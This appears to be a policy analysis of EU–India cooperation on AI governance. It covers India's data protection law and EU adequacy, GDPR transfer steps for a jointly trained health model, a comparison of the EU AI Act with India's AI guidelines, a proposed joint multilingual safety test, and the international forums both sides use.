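Anand Sharma, then India's commerce minister, told a French minister in early 2013 that the EU's offers on remotely delivered services would be commercially meaningful only if India had data secure status, TaxTMI reported. By September, when the talks had stalled, he still called the status vital, according to EximGuru's *Data secure status for India is vital* (2013).

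### Would Indian law qualify?

India had no general data protection law during those first talks. Parliament enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, and the government published the accompanying rules on 13 November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs the GDPR* (2026). Companies have until May 2027 to comply (India Briefing, *India DPDP Act Compliance 2027*, 2026). The Commission therefore cannot yet judge how the law works in practice, and several of the law's provisions would make a positive finding difficult.

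The most serious problem is probably that Section 17 allows the central government to exempt any public body it names from the entire Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. EU law also makes exceptions for security, but the EU's Court of Justice requires them to be necessary and proportionate. The court struck down data arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers.

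Section 17 also exempts outsourced work from most of the Act's duties and individual rights. The exemption applies when an Indian company processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client, though the company must still keep the data secure. This suits companies that already follow European rules under their contracts. But an adequacy decision would replace those contractual safeguards with Indian law, which gives Europeans little protection when their data is outsourced.

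The Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, may not be independent enough. The Act requires it to function independently, but the central government appoints its members for two-year terms and can reappoint them. That gives members a reason to avoid displeasing the government, which is one of the largest users of personal data in India.

The Act's rules on transfers abroad cause two problems. The bigger one for adequacy is that Section 16 permits transfers to every country except those the government chooses to restrict, so European data could move on from India to a country with weak protection. The other is that the 2025 rules allow the government to make certain large data users keep specified kinds of data in India. American negotiators have called India's localisation provisions a trade barrier, according to The Hans India's *Data, Trade and Diplomacy*.

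By comparison, the Commission launched the formal process for Brazil's adequacy decision on 5 September 2025 and adopted the decision on 27 January 2026, the day the Indian trade talks concluded, according to Inside Privacy's *Mudual Adequacy Decision*. But Brazil had passed its data protection law in 2018 and later set up an independent authority, and eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* cites both as grounds for the decision.

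Neither the EU nor India has announced adequacy talks. In the January 2026 Strategic Agenda, published by the Council of the EU, leaders promised only to "strengthen engagements on robust data protection frameworks". An adequacy decision before India's compliance deadline in May 2027 seems very unlikely.

### A worked example: a health model trained in India

Suppose a hospital in Munich and a research institute in Bengaluru want to train a model that detects eye disease. The hospital has scans and medical records from 50,000 patients, and the institute has the computers. To send the records to India, the hospital would have to go through these steps:

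1. It establishes a legal basis for using health data in research, such as the patients' consent. It would need this even if the data stayed in Munich.
2. It signs standard contractual clauses with the institute. These are ready-made terms from the Commission that commit the recipient to European levels of protection and give patients rights they can enforce.
3. It carries out a transfer impact assessment, to check whether Indian law, including the state's powers to obtain data, would prevent the institute from keeping those commitments.
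4. If the assessment finds a risk, it adds protection, for example by replacing names with codes and keeping the key in Munich. If the risk remains too high, it cannot send the records under these clauses.

An adequacy decision covering the institute would remove the last three steps. Without one, transfers from the EU need the clauses and the assessment, as the law firm CMS confirms. The trade agreement does not change that. A large hospital with experienced lawyers can manage this, but a startup might give up.

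The partners could also avoid sending the records at all. The hospital could train the model on its own computers with code from Bengaluru and share only the finished model, after checking that nobody could extract patients' details from it. Properly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but detailed medical records are hard to anonymise. Giving the Indian researchers remote access would not help, because EU regulators treat that as a transfer too.

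Coded records may become easier to share if the EU narrows its definition of personal data. The Commission proposed this in November 2025, but member states dropped it from their draft after data protection authorities objected, techUK reported.

In February 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, blocked a request by the European Investment Bank to send even contact details to India and a few other countries, according to Sur (2025), in *EU data watchdog blocks EIB data transfer to India, citing privacy concerns*. The supervisor later clarified that it had not assessed Indian law and that the bank had failed to demonstrate appropriate safeguards, Creative First reported. The case matters for the council because the same supervisor oversees the Commission, including the European AI Office. If the AI Office wanted to share personal data with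 the IndiaAI Mission, it would need to prepare its safeguards better than the bank did.

Most of the council's AI promises do not depend on transfers of personal data. Officials can compare how they assess risk, or test a language model on questions written for the purpose, without using anyone's medical records. The data dispute could explain slow progress on AI for healthcare, and perhaps on data sets of recorded speech, but not the lack of a joint testing method.

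### Did the trade talks crowd out AI?

The best argument for blaming the trade talks is that the ministers responsible for them also helped lead the council. Šefčovič and Goyal, the two trade chiefs, were among its co-chairs in February 2025, while the talks were still going on, according to the EEAS statement. There was less overlap below ministerial level, because trade officials led the negotiations while the Commission's digital department and India's IT ministry handle AI. Some digital officials probably advised on the digital trade chapter, but that work was largely over by July 2025.

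The dates of the negotiating rounds, which the European Commission lists, allow a rough check:

| Period | Trade negotiations | AI in the council and at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to September 2024 | Nine rounds | A promise to explore cooperation |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | No formal rounds | The council's most specific promises |
| March to October 2025 | Five rounds | AI on a working group's agenda, no published result |
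| January 2026 | Talks concluded | Leaders adopt detailed AI clauses |
| February to July 2026 | Legal revision and preparation for signing | Ministers agree only to explore a roadmap |

The table gives some support to the idea that the trade talks crowded out work on AI. Ministers made their most specific AI promises during a pause in the trade rounds, and nothing visible came of them once the talks became busy again. But in July 2026, almost six months after the talks concluded and a year after the agreement in principle on digital trade, ministers still only agreed to explore an AI roadmap, with data governance as a possible topic. If the trade talks had been the only obstacle, the AI commitments should have become firmer by then, but they had become weaker.

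Six months is a short period to judge by, and the two sides were still negotiating during it. They held further rounds on a separate investment agreement in March and May 2026, and in late November Paquet was still urging them to finish it before the December summit. The trade agreement also needed legal checks and translation.

The two sides still found time for other technology work. In January they had agreed only to exploratory talks on India joining Horizon Europe. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations for an agreement* (2026) authorised formal negotiations in June, and in July the two sides agreed to start them. Horizon Europe had an established procedure for admitting new countries, whereas officials would have had to design a joint AI programme themselves. This may partly explain why the two sides made more progress on Horizon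 Europe than on AI, and it is unrelated to the trade agreement.

The EU's work with the United States is stronger evidence that neither obstacle was decisive. When the EU and the US published their list of AI terms in May 2023, they had no free trade agreement and no general adequacy arrangement, because the Commission did not replace the one struck down in 2020 until July 2023. However, the US had more developed AI policies than India, and it had already agreed with the EU on the outline of a new data arrangement.

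## Have EU and Indian AI policies moved closer, and through which forums?

EU and Indian AI policies are a little closer than when the council first met, mostly because each side changed its policies for its own reasons. The EU postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act. India said in November 2025 that it needed no general AI law, but now intends to consult on one. An Indian government committee has also adopted some of the same definitions as the EU. Both sides signed several non-binding international declarations on AI. There is no good evidence that the council caused any of these changes.

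### The two sets of rules

The fullest statement of Indian policy is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by a committee that India's IT ministry appointed. The committee wants to govern the uses of AI through existing laws and sector regulators, and to leave the underlying technology unregulated. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but it also regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

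| | EU | India |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Non-binding guidelines alongside existing laws; consultation on an AI law delayed |
| Risk categories | Legal categories, including banned practices and high-risk systems | Six descriptive types of risk; national framework still to come |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all developers, more for the most advanced models | No special duties; voluntary commitments |
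| Liability | Fines under the AI Act; compensation under other laws | Graded liability proposed |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for the most advanced models, and later for high-risk systems | National database proposed, with no penalties for reporting |
| Bodies in charge | European AI Office and national authorities | IT ministry and sector regulators; AI Safety Institute advises |

The AI Act also applies to Indian companies that sell AI in Europe. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. An Indian company that sells AI recruitment software in Germany will therefore have to meet the EU's high-risk duties, whatever Indian law requires.

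The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives later dates, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, which leaves more time to prepare. In the recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators explain that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

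The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

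Indian developers face no such duties, but their liability is uncertain. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", such as telecoms companies and cyber cafés, from liability for other people's content. The Indian committee doubted that this protection extends to AI systems that generate or modify content, and recommended amending the Act. It also proposed basing a company's liability on its role, the level of risk and how much care it took.

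The EU has no special liability law for AI either, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025. However, a new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and people harmed by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

The EU makes reporting AI incidents mandatory, while India encourages it. The Indian committee wants companies, public bodies and individuals to report harm to a national database, with confidentiality for organisations that report their own failures. This might bring in more reports of minor failures than a legal duty would, but a company could choose not to report a serious one.

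India's AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, while regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would enforce the law in their own sectors. The Institute is therefore a closer counterpart to the EU AI Office's technical staff than the IndiaAI Mission as a whole. Because the Institute is part of the Mission, the cooperation that ministers announced in February 2025 could have included it from the start.

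The EU and India define some shared terms differently. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Indian committee uses the term for disruption to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change, and lists loss of control separately. Officials who agreed to cooperate on systemic risk could easily have different problems in mind, which is a practical reason to agree on a list of terms, as the EU did with the United States.

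### Where the two sides have come closer

The policies are most alike on deepfakes. Since August 2026 the EU has required people who publish deepfakes to label them, and providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. In December the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. India tightened its rules on deepfakes and mislabelling earlier in 2026, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच सरकार अब बड़ा कदम* (2026).

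The Guidelines define a deepfake in exactly the same words as the AI Act. The committee's and the EU's definitions of an AI system both closely follow the OECD's. The committee also borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, human rights violations and damage to property or the environment. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers nearly the same harms, so the EU and India could compare reports of serious cases without first agreeing on what to count.

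India has also moved towards legislation:

- On 15 February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office, still presented the Guidelines as putting innovation before restraint.
- In April a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*.
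- In July Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed (Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).
- On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety and deepfakes among its subjects, The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported.
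- On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).
- By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

An Indian AI law could differ from the EU's AI Act, since the committee advised regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as licences and mandatory approvals, unless necessary. India may even be moving away from the EU on copyright. The committee was open to an exception for text and data mining, which the EU already has, but a month later an expert panel under India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence with royalties instead.

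EU legislators attributed their changes to late standards and Indian officials attributed theirs to growing risks, and neither cited the council. The diplomacy passage of the Guidelines lists the G20, the UN, the OECD and the AI Impact Summit, but not the council. Baum and Sharma come closest to crediting the council, writing that it has provided a platform for aligning regulatory frameworks and coordinating work on AI risk management and standards. They give no example, and their description fits the EU–US council's roadmap better than anything the EU and India have published.

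### How limited convergence could work

Several analysts argue that the EU and India can cooperate on AI governance without having similar laws. Blarel recommends frameworks that are compatible but not fully aligned, and CEIAS suggests shared testing methods, multilingual benchmarks and safety assessments.

A multilingual safety test is probably the easiest place to begin. Suppose the AI Office and India's AI Safety Institute want to know whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice more often in smaller languages:

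1. They agree on a few hundred questions and on what counts as a dangerous answer.
2. Native speakers write versions in, say, Polish, Portuguese, Tamil and Hindi, because literal translations often miss how people really ask about their health.
3. Both bodies run the same models with the same settings and compare their scores. They could start with models that anyone can download, such as Mistral's open models from France and the 105-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Sarvam AI.
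4. Each side uses the results under its own rules. The AI Office could follow up with a provider under the AI Act, while an Indian health regulator could issue guidance to hospitals.

The test needs no patient records, source code or new law. In 2025 the European Commission and a group of national AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, ran a similar test of two models in ten languages. One of the languages was Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, but India's institute did not take part.

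Baum and Sharma recommend larger joint benchmarks, on which the EU's Alliance for Language Technologies would work with the Indian language programmes BHASHINI, BharatGen and AI4Bharat. The partners would also agree on how to describe and license their data sets.

Common technical standards would take longer but could save companies more money. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. India could recommend the same standard without making it compulsory, so an Indian exporter could build one system for both markets. The committee already wants India to publish common standards on fairness, cyber security and content authentication. Machine-readable marks for AI-generated content look like a good candidate, because both sides want to identify such content and companies already have an industry standard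 for it.

A more ambitious option is Article 39 of the AI Act, which allows testing bodies outside the EU to certify high-risk systems for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, an Indian laboratory could certify Indian products for sale in the EU. This would help only some companies, because the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own products.

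CEIAS also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision before a full launch. Joint sandboxes would probably have to wait, because the EU has postponed its deadline for national ones to August 2027 and the Indian committee listed its pilots as a medium-term step.

### India's work in global forums

India took a leading role in four international processes on AI between 2023 and 2026. The EU joined all four resulting declarations, none of which is legally binding.

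In the declaration they adopted in New Delhi in September 2023, under India's presidency, G20 leaders reaffirmed the group's 2019 AI principles, listed concerns such as transparency, human oversight and privacy, and promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". The EU, itself a G20 member, agreed to this while negotiating the AI Act. India later used similar language to justify having no AI law. The passage on AI was broad enough to fit both policies, so it is poor evidence that they converged.

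The Global Partnership on AI, which India and the EU helped found in 2020, may have mattered more. India hosted its ministerial meeting in December 2023 and chaired the Partnership in 2024, when members agreed to merge it with the OECD's work on AI. India does not belong to the OECD, so the merger gave it a regular place in discussions there. This could help explain why the Indian committee relied on OECD definitions, but the committee does not say so, and the definitions are publicly available. The council had promised in 2023 to coordinate the two sides' work in the Partnership, but there is no sign that the council influenced the merger.

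Modi and French President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. India, the EU and dozens of other participants signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement shows some agreement on broad aims, but it did not commit India or the EU to change a rule or run a joint test. The council adopted its most specific AI wording 17 days later, but there is no evidence that the summit prompted it.

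India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. When India published the summit's declaration on 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the EU, the United States and China. The declaration focuses on spreading the benefits of AI and supports several voluntary initiatives, including the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Critics objected that the text was generic and contained no enforceable safety commitments. The criticism is fair, although a stricter text would probably have lost some of the larger signatories. The Commons could still become useful to the EU and India if both contribute tests.

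The EU and India also held joint panels at the summit. One covered the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The topic was sensible because the Indian committee prefers voluntary measures of this kind, although in the EU the code is backed by binding law. A panel can explain the code to Indian officials and companies, but it does not commit India to adopting any of it.

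### Agreements with France and Germany

India has also made AI agreements with individual EU countries. Its declaration with France covers industrial partnerships, research on large language models, and AI norms and standards, according to CEIAS. Its pact with Germany covers industrial AI, responsible AI, talent and public services. The pact also provides for the two countries to exchange experience on the EU AI Act, which one might expect the council to handle. Italy, Sweden, Finland and Czechia also have arrangements or joint statements with India that include AI.

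These agreements have the advantage of being close to companies and research institutes. Blarel writes that cooperation often advances more effectively through countries such as France and Germany, but warns that this approach could undermine a coherent EU strategy. The agreements are still mostly statements of intent, like the council's own promises. A member state also cannot relax the AI Act for Indian companies or take over the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models.

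### Did the other channels replace the council or build on it?

These channels may have made the council redundant on AI. The French and German agreements support this reading because they overlap with the council's subjects, covering language models, standards and the AI Act. Virkkunen's emphasis on the AI Impact Summit's declaration after the council's own meeting in July 2026 also supports it. But like the council, the summits and the member states have not produced a joint EU–India safety test or standard, so the work ministers assigned to the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission is still undone.

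Alternatively, the council may have supplied contacts that the summits then used. The best evidence for this is the ECDPM discussion in Brussels in October 2025, held on the day Working Group 1 met. Krishnan spoke there about India's plans for the AI Impact Summit and its growing ties with AI safety institutes, and Heikkilä of the AI Office was also on the programme. Three months later, EU and Indian leaders promised to work together on the summit, and the joint panels took place within weeks.

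The order of events makes this reading plausible but does not show that the working group arranged the panels. European and Indian officials could also meet through the Global Partnership, to which both sides had belonged since 2020. An agenda or invitation from Working Group 1 that mentioned the panels would largely settle the question, but neither side has published one.
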